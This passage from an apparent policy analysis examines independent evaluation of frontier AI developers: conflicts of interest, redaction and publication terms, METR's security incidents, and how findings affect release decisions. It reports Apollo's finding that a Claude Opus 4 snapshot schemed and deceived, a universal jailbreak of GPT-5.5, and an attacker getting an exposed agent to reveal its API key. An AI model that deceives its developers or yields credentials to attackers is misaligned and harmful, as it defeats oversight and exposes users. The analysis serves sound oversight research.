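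### The AI Act's conditions for notified bodies

EU law regulates many of these conflicts for notified bodies. Article 31 of the AI Act contains the main rules, and Article 33 covers subcontracting.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Financial and other ties | The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system |
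| Work on AI systems | The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations |
| Consultancy | The body may not do work that could compromise its independent judgement, and the Act singles out consultancy |
| Impartiality | The body must have documented procedures that protect its impartiality |
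| Competence | The body needs enough expertise of its own to judge work that outside experts do for it |
| Subcontracting | The subcontractor must meet the same conditions, the body must inform the authority that designated it, and the body remains fully responsible |

Decision 768/2008, the EU's general template for product laws, prohibits assessment bodies from tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. A body whose assessors earned a bonus for every certificate would have trouble showing that it was impartial.

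These conditions are stricter than any that apply to frontier evaluators today. A consulting company that helped customers install a provider's face-recognition system could hardly certify that system under Article 31. Accenture has a similar commercial relationship with Anthropic, but no law prevents it from evaluating Anthropic's models.

The provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees, except for the public-sector biometric systems that a market surveillance authority assesses. The body needs the provider's agreement to subcontract any of the work. This requirement helps protect trade secrets, but a provider could use it to keep out a specialist it expects to be tough.

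A notified body can therefore meet every condition in Article 31 and still compete for customers by being easy to satisfy. The risk is greatest where the body has to judge, for instance, whether a dataset is representative enough. Supervision provides some protection, because the national authority that designates a body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts. But either would need evidence that the body had been too lenient, which a certificate alone won't provide.

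### The Gujarat pollution-audit trial

The strongest experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a two-year trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

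The trial covered 473 plants. The economists randomly left 240 of them under the existing system and put the other 233 under new rules:

- The plant no longer picked its auditor, because the trial assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
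- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Under the existing system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups of the trial reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

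The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mainly because the heaviest polluters cut theirs. Honest reports could have improved the regulator's records without reducing pollution, but the plants seem to have expected the regulator to act once the reports were accurate.

Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, or back-checks alone might produce most of the effect.

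### What carries over to AI assessment

The trial gives good reason to doubt that professional standards alone will keep a paid assessor honest. Gujarat already licensed its auditors and limited how long each could audit the same plant, yet false reports were routine. Frontier evaluators may well be more principled, and many took up the work because they worry about AI. But Accenture and other large firms with more ordinary commercial motives are now entering the field.

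METR refuses payment, but that matches only one part of the Gujarat design. Anthropic chose METR and controls its access, and no independent team routinely repeats METR's work. The trial can't show whether removing the fee would be enough by itself.

Random assignment would be difficult for frontier models. In Gujarat, many auditors could take the same kinds of measurement, but only a few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a lottery gave that task to a cybersecurity company, the assessment would be nearly worthless despite its independence. A public body could instead choose among the qualified evaluators for each subject, which would at least take the choice away from the developer. The European Commission can already appoint experts in this way to evaluate a general-purpose model.

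Back-checks also depend on something definite to measure again. An engineer can put a new probe in a chimney and compare the readings, as long as the plant is running in the same way. But two teams testing an AI model may get different results because one used better prompts or tools, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either had lied.

Some parts of an AI assessment, however, can be repeated like a chimney reading. A second team could recount the refusals in a set of biology transcripts, rerun a sample of coding tasks on the same saved model, or compare a staff survey's original answers with the published summary. It couldn't settle whether a developer's overall risk is "very low" by repeating a measurement. Back-checks should therefore work better on the measurements behind a tier decision than on the final judgement.

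The effect on pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that exceeded legal limits. Most evaluators of frontier models report to the developer, and a developer that dislikes an accurate report can often release the model anyway.

Notified bodies are a closer match to the Gujarat auditors. They will assess many systems from many providers, and some of what they measure, such as a face-recognition system's error rate, is easy to measure again. The EU could let a public authority assign them and collect their fees through a common pool, but the AI Act provides for neither.

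### Who audits the auditors

Published minimum conditions such as AEF-1 are the easiest kind of supervision to introduce, and evaluators already use them. They set the same questions for every evaluator, so missing answers are easier to notice. But a voluntary standard doesn't bind evaluators that never adopt it, and SecureBio's experience with Astra shows that an evaluator can go ahead with far less than the recommended time.

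Accreditation would also check whether auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for frontier AI auditors with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialities. An organisation could then qualify to audit a developer's information security without needing expertise in biological weapons. The programme would need a way to hold poor auditors accountable, or developers could use the certificate mainly for publicity.

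Fathom wants the government to license verification organisations, which would test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". Fathom helped to draft some of the original FRONTIER Act, which included the licensing idea, and OpenAI has backed that part of the bill. California will start a more modest version, a register of AI auditors, in 2029.

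A licence shows that an organisation was fit to do audits when it applied. Someone has to inspect its later audits to find out whether they are any good. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, to do this for financial audits in the United States. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from such audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, oversees it.

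Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit for AI on the same model. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope a nonprofit could keep up with the industry better than a government agency could. In the meantime, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public analyses of how good existing audits are.

An AI version of the PCAOB would not by itself change who pays. Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, so inspections have to make a lenient audit more costly than losing a client. Suppose a favourable report earns an auditor $1 million in future fees. If inspectors recheck one audit in ten and catch a false conclusion in half of those checks, the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for a false report to lose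 money on average. Few AI evaluators could pay that much, so the threat of losing accreditation, and the income that depends on it, would probably deter them more than a fine.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection by checking more audits or checking them more thoroughly, but they would need staff as skilled as the evaluators. Many of these staff would come from the same few dozen organisations as the evaluators and have the same friends. Inspectors would also need the transcripts, questionnaires and correspondence behind each audit, so evaluators would have to keep these records and developers would have to let another outside body read them.

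## Confidentiality, redaction and the right to publish

A developer's records could leak from any outside body that reads them, so developers give assessors access only under a confidentiality agreement. The same agreement usually determines who controls the published report. If a company redacts a paragraph, the public can't tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

### What developers withhold, and from whom

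Anthropic withholds some material even from METR's embedded team, including customer data and legally privileged advice. Customers never agreed to let outsiders read their conversations, and a company that shares its lawyers' advice may lose the right to withhold it in court.

A developer may show an assessor other material, such as a transcript of a working exploit or the steps towards a biological weapon, but keep it from the public. Readers lose fairly little from this, provided someone independent has read the material. To judge a tier decision, readers need to know how often the model succeeded and how hard the task was, and the developer can report both without publishing the dangerous details.

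Trade secrets cause more trouble. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a developer finds a training method that doubles its rate of progress, that method may be the best evidence that the next model will cross a dangerous threshold early, but publishing the evidence would reveal the method to competitors.

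### How assessors keep secrets

METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a mutual one with Anthropic for its May review. Such agreements mainly give a developer a remedy after a leak, so METR also has rules to prevent leaks.

In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and only they can generate or read the model's output. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when speaking to a colleague who knows the developer's name. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display,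 or confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, which narrows down what it does have.

METR staff who comment on a developer may use only public information and should avoid sweeping judgements about what it can do. This protects secrets, but it also prevents a researcher who has seen something troubling from hinting at it in an interview. The official report is the main outlet for what METR learns in private, so it matters a great deal who can stop or edit it.

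Anthropic gives METR's embedded team company hardware, which makes it easier to keep sensitive files on Anthropic's own systems. The hardware may also let Anthropic see which files the team opens.

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to have documented procedures, covering both staff and subcontractors, for protecting what they learn during an assessment. Staff must also keep this information secret from everyone except the notifying authorities in the country where they work. A notified body that finds a serious flaw in a face-recognition system therefore can't simply publish the provider's test data, but a public authority can see the data and judge whether the body handled the case properly. METR has no supervising authority of this kind.

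### METR's two security incidents

Developers have some reason to worry about how well evaluators protect secrets. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently switched the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. The attacker then ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks.

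The key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing. The model's developer had also granted the credits for free, so METR had no bill to alert it and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. METR had described strict security controls a month earlier, but this researcher had put the key on a machine that those controls didn't cover.

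The second incident came closer to exposing sensitive material. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, phished staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. During the same period, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have let an outsider read unpublished evaluation data. The database behind it should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model output.

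An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

These incidents justify demanding better security from evaluators before sharing secrets with them. But a veto on METR's reports would not have stopped either attack, so the incidents are not a reason to let a developer control what evaluators conclude.

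### Four sets of publication terms

METR's published terms differ considerably from one job to the next.

| Arrangement | What the developer could block | What METR could tell readers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for OpenAI, June 2026 | The post, which needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams | That OpenAI had to approve the post, and anything that depended only on public information | METR says it changed no conclusions and did not alter the tone |
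| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | The whole review, through a general veto, or sensitive passages in it | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything | Anthropic used neither power |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Disclosure of the company's own non-public information, but not the public report itself | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Some supporting details came out without a specific note |
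| Anthropic's October 2026 terms for its upper two access tiers | Defined kinds of information, with no veto over findings | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed | METR's embedded team had only just begun work |

METR's arrangement with OpenAI depended heavily on trust. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and not interfere with judgements about risk. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR's view that Sol was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement relied partly on OpenAI's private benchmark scores. If those scores had led METR to the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from publishing it. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

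Anthropic's veto over the May review was formally broader, but METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, which made the veto harder to use unnoticed. If evaluators complete 30 reviews, 10 of them unfavourable, and developers veto 6 of those 10, the public sees only 4 unfavourable reviews out of 24, and the unfavourable share falls from 33% to 17%. If the evaluators had announced every review at the start, readers would at least know that six were never published.

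The Frontier Risk Report had the opposite weakness. No company could block it, but any could have silently left the exercise at an early stage. METR says that, to preserve its working relationships, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Even an evaluator with the final say over its text may therefore soften it a little.

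Anthropic's October terms are the strongest of the four for an evaluator, but only in the upper two tiers. CNA says the permitted redactions cover areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, so their limits are somewhat unclear. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says new evaluators need this supervision while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is understandable, but it means a new evaluator must write reports that Anthropic approves before it can criticise the company freely.

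### The October dispute over control

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

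Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

These statements still leave developers a lot of room to control what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the developer can remove the evidence that makes a criticism convincing, even without a right to approve the full text.

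The companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. One proposed safeguard was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams. That might prevent some leaks, but staff would be less likely to discuss a problem with evaluators while a colleague watched. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could comply with a rule for individuals by keeping its teams separate, but a rule for whole organisations would force it to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few evaluators able to compare them.

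On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be incompatible with constant observation by the developer. Prompt publication matters because even a developer without a veto can make a finding useless by taking months to clear it.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It promised that METR may publicly question redactions, which meets part of the proposal. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work.

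The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why prompt, full access and a right to publish don't resolve every problem. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

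They also acknowledged being careful not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. That concern is reasonable, since no one could make OpenAI invite them back. But it also means an evaluator may hold back criticism most after the most serious incidents. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

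### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, along with a review of the matching section in Anthropic's August risk report. METR wanted to know how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

The work for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) began before the embedded programme and had less favourable publication terms. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that information had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

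Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and some of that data covered earlier years. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of algorithmic efficiency and of computing used for training
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
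- figures for code production and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI did on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, but it gave METR a lot of time with two researchers whom METR considers the best informed at the company on measuring this acceleration.

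METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

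In the companion review, METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with Anthropic's other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the published report could hardly have established this, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators this kind of access. The finding also concerns the evidence behind a tier decision, because METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The understatement doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

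The full report METR submitted ran to about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included the detailed analysis of bottlenecks and a fuller description of the data. METR gave readers a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. It said that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

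Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

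The roadmap argument is plausible. If a few changes to Anthropic's research process doubled its pace, publishing them could well speed up its competitors. But the argument would also justify withholding almost any good explanation of why a company is accelerating, since competitors can learn from the same facts that convince a reader. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping those facts private and was preparing to go public when it made the redactions, so it isn't well placed to judge alone how much secrecy safety requires.

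The October terms for embedded evaluators might have made it harder for Anthropic to make the same redactions. A description of how staff use AI agents is neither customer data nor legal advice, and it would count as model architecture only if that term were read broadly. If Anthropic redacted it anyway, METR could dispute the redaction in public. How Anthropic handles the embedded team's first report on a similar subject will help show what "narrowly defined" means in practice.

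### What a reader can still check

The main public figure in METR's assessment is an estimate that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Outsiders can test the public models on this trend, but not the internal ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

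That gap matters because the acceleration is much less obvious without the unreleased models. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. To reject that argument, a reader has to trust scores that Anthropic supplied and METR examined.

Two weeks later, METR published some evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's redactions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own evaluations of public models to study abilities relevant to AI research. This provides a partial check on the general direction, though it can't show what was happening with Anthropic's internal models. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate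 agrees with METR's range but isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from Anthropic.

The staff surveys are public only in outline. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. At first sight, this is hard to square with progress that is only twice as fast. But the two figures can both be right if AI speeds up only part of the process. Let s be the share of the original research time that AI makes 12 times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then runs twice as fast if:

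1 / ((1 − s) + s/12) = 2, so s ≈ 0.55

In this simple model, AI would have to speed up about 55% of the work. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. The calculation shows that the published figures are compatible, but either could still be wrong. The employees may have overestimated their productivity, which METR has warned people often do, and readers can't examine the individual answers.

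The claim about bottlenecks is the hardest to check. METR could publish its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and another expert with the same evidence might reach a different conclusion. Public benchmarks can't show whether Anthropic is about to run short of data or compute for experiments. Readers will learn more if progress slows during the next year, but a developer has to decide on safeguards before then.

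METR had much less access for its May review than it had in November, but readers could follow the review's criticism of the staff survey's answer options without having to trust METR's judgement. In November, METR investigated a more important question with much better evidence, but readers had to take more of the answer on trust.

An assessor can sometimes reduce this problem by checking the redactions themselves. In 2025, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. An assessor's access to the full text doesn't mean it approved every cut, so readers should look for an explicit judgement about the redactions.

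Someone other than METR could read the unredacted November report. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for it. Officials could then ask METR how it reached its conclusions without publishing the roadmap that McCandlish fears. A second evaluator could do the same job under a nondisclosure agreement and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic could also release some of the redacted evidence later, once competitors had little left to learn from it.

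## How findings reach the release decision

An outside assessor can find a serious problem, describe it accurately and publish it, and the developer may still release the model on schedule. What a finding changes depends on who receives it and what that person then has to do. It can act on a release in four ways:

- Advice: the developer may read the finding and ignore it.
- A duty to answer: the developer may go ahead, but must explain in writing what it did about the finding.
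- A launch condition: the developer may not release the model until it meets a requirement, such as fixing a flaw.
- A legal refusal: someone outside the company can make the release unlawful.

No outside body can block a frontier model's release. Notified bodies can refuse a certificate, but only for other kinds of system, and the European Commission would normally act after a model is on the market, by restricting or recalling it. Evaluators of frontier models mostly give advice, and the developer's own rules largely determine who receives it.

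### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The report and any outside feedback available by then go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

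Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models would create anyway.

Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

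If an evaluator thinks a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic disagrees, the evaluator's opinion doesn't trigger the compulsory review, so the review could miss the disputes that most need a second opinion. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help, if automation is plausibly responsible for much of the difference and further acceleration is likely. METR's November estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and mostly because of AI, comes close to that description.

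According to the version history of Anthropic's policy (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since 29 April, and it must approve the reviewers. It can request a review even if management doesn't agree that a model crossed a threshold. However, the review may be private, and the policy doesn't let the trust block a release because of an unfavourable review unless the release already requires the trust's approval.

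The reviewers also get the report only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust look at the report, and says it may require this later.

Reviewers are supposed to state any disagreement with the report's key claims, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to reply, so they have to rely on persuasion. Anthropic intends their judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees. There is some basis for this, since at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report and could check whether a critical reviewer was right.

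Outside findings constrained Anthropic more under earlier versions of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied required safeguards to capability levels. If a reviewer showed that a safeguard fell short, Anthropic had to fix it or break its commitment. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic could now accept a reviewer's finding that the risk is high and still release the model, if it acknowledges the risk and argues that the benefits justify it.

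GovAI reasonably thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. However, Anthropic's new commitments are much harder for an outsider to enforce. An evaluator can test whether a filter works, but can't easily establish how close Anthropic's competitors are to building a similar model.

### Who decides at OpenAI

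Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can decide that the model crossed the threshold, decide that it didn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include tests by outsiders. If the model needs safeguards, the group reviews a separate report on them and can recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

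The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. An evaluator with a serious objection would do well to raise it with the committee, because the staff who arranged the evaluation may not be able to stop a release.

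Outside testing is optional at each step. OpenAI commits to independent capability tests only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for an expert opinion on its evidence, and it considers any opinion it receives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, also provides that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI has described the independent evaluations of GPT-5 as a supplement to its own Preparedness tests.

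Two of OpenAI's principles give weight to an outside evaluator's findings. The company treats the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a higher outside score should count for more than a lower internal one. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August. If OpenAI applied both principles consistently, a credible outside result above a threshold would usually move a model into the higher tier.

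Under the governance framework, OpenAI also won't deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI judges what is acceptable, so an outside finding helps enforce this condition only if OpenAI finds it convincing.

For models sold in the EU, the same framework comes close to requiring OpenAI to respond to outside findings. OpenAI must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. A strong outside finding could provide those grounds. OpenAI would then have to reassess the risk and document its reasoning for the AI Office, but it could keep selling the model in the meantime.

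### One test under the four arrangements

In this invented example, a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. In the developer's own test, its model solves 76 tasks, or 38%. Ten days before the planned launch, an outside evaluator gives the model better tools and more time, and it solves 110, or 55%. The stronger safeguards would take 30 days to build and another five to test.

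Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 17 percentage points, which is about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. It is less certain that the model's true success rate with the better tools is above 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the outside score is roughly:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.55 ± 0.07

So the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 62%. The developer might also suspect that the evaluator's tools gave the model hints.

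| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Earliest launch | Who settles the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Day 10 | The developer |
| Duty to answer | Explain in writing why it accepts or rejects the 55% | Day 10 | The developer, though readers of the answer can judge it |
| Launch condition | Build and test the safeguards, or show that the 55% is invalid | Day 35, unless the score proves invalid | Whoever the rule names |
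| Legal refusal | Satisfy the assessor or win an appeal | Day 35, plus the time for a new decision | The assessor, or whoever hears the appeal |

If the result is only advice, the evaluator sends it to its contact at the company. At OpenAI, the contact could pass it to the Safety Advisory Group, which might order a deep dive or recommend the stronger safeguards before leadership decides. Or, given the internal score of 38%, the group could conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. At Anthropic, the result would become part of the case that goes to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. At either company, if the contact doesn't pass the result on, the people who approve the launch may never hear of it.

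A duty to answer makes that last outcome much less likely, because someone has to sign the reply. If the developer wrote that real attackers couldn't build the evaluator's tools, but the evaluator had downloaded them for free, the reply would look bad and a regulator or court could use it later, though the model would still launch on day 10.

The wording of a launch condition matters most. If the condition refers to the developer's own test score, 38% satisfies it regardless of the outside result. If it refers to the highest credible score from any test, the developer has to build the safeguards. But if the developer decides which scores are credible, the condition may constrain it little more than advice would.

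A legal refusal would stop the launch even if the developer disagreed. It would also do the most damage if the evaluator was wrong, so an assessor with the power to refuse should probably have better evidence than an adviser needs. At the same 55% success rate, the assessor would need about 380 tasks to put the whole confidence interval above 50%. Someone should also read the transcripts to see whether the tools leaked any answers. An adviser with ten days left could reasonably report the result without doing all this.

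### What developers did with three sets of findings

In 2025, Apollo Research tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had saved during training. When deception would help the snapshot reach its goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it inside or outside Anthropic. Apollo thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic published the advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. The company said that the snapshot had followed harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily, and that further training had largely fixed this.

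Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in the literal sense by not releasing the snapshot Apollo had tested. But it released a later version to customers, relying mainly on its own tests to conclude that this version was acceptable. A launch condition could have required Apollo to repeat its tests on the final model. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing Apollo's recommendation, which it could have kept private.

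The gpt-oss release shows what a written answer can add. OpenAI released the models with open weights on 5 August 2025, so it could not withdraw them later. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a malicious group could do with the models. METR, SecureBio and another outside expert reviewed the method.

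According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. The figures combine all the reviewers, so they don't show how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI acted on.

OpenAI added a new test of debugging laboratory protocols, updated an outdated virology test and clarified its assumptions about attackers' resources. The card also names the three urgent recommendations that it rejected:

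- Running every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had partly tried this already and expected limited gains.
- Dropping ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, from the criteria for its biology threshold. OpenAI thought this would leave a gap, and didn't want to make broader changes to its criteria just before a release.
- Changing how it scored refusals when comparing open and closed models. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the tasks in question.

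OpenAI published its reasons, so readers can judge them. They can also compare OpenAI's version with METR's own account of the recommendations and OpenAI's response, published in October. No law or contract is known to have required OpenAI to publish its answers, and it could choose not to next time. OpenAI's reluctance to change the criteria so close to release suggests that reviewers who want to question a threshold itself should start earlier.

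Government testers had a more direct effect on GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI said the version it launched was protected against the universal jailbreak the UK AI Security Institute had found. The institute couldn't legally stop the release, but its advice seems to have worked much like a condition for launch.

A jailbreak is an unusually easy finding to act on. OpenAI's engineers can run the attack themselves, change a filter and run it again, and nobody has to reconsider the model's tier. Apollo's advice on the Opus 4 snapshot was harder to act on because it required a judgement about how much deception was too much. Even in the GPT-5.5 case, the final assurance that the fix had worked came from red-teaming that OpenAI had arranged, rather than from the institute.

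OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before anyone publishes them. This is one of the seven principles the company set out for outside assessors on 22 September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principle makes good sense for a jailbreak, since early publication would help attackers, but less sense for a finding that the developer chose the wrong tier. There may then be nothing to patch, and waiting could keep the disagreement private until after the launch.

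### Reviews that arrive after the release

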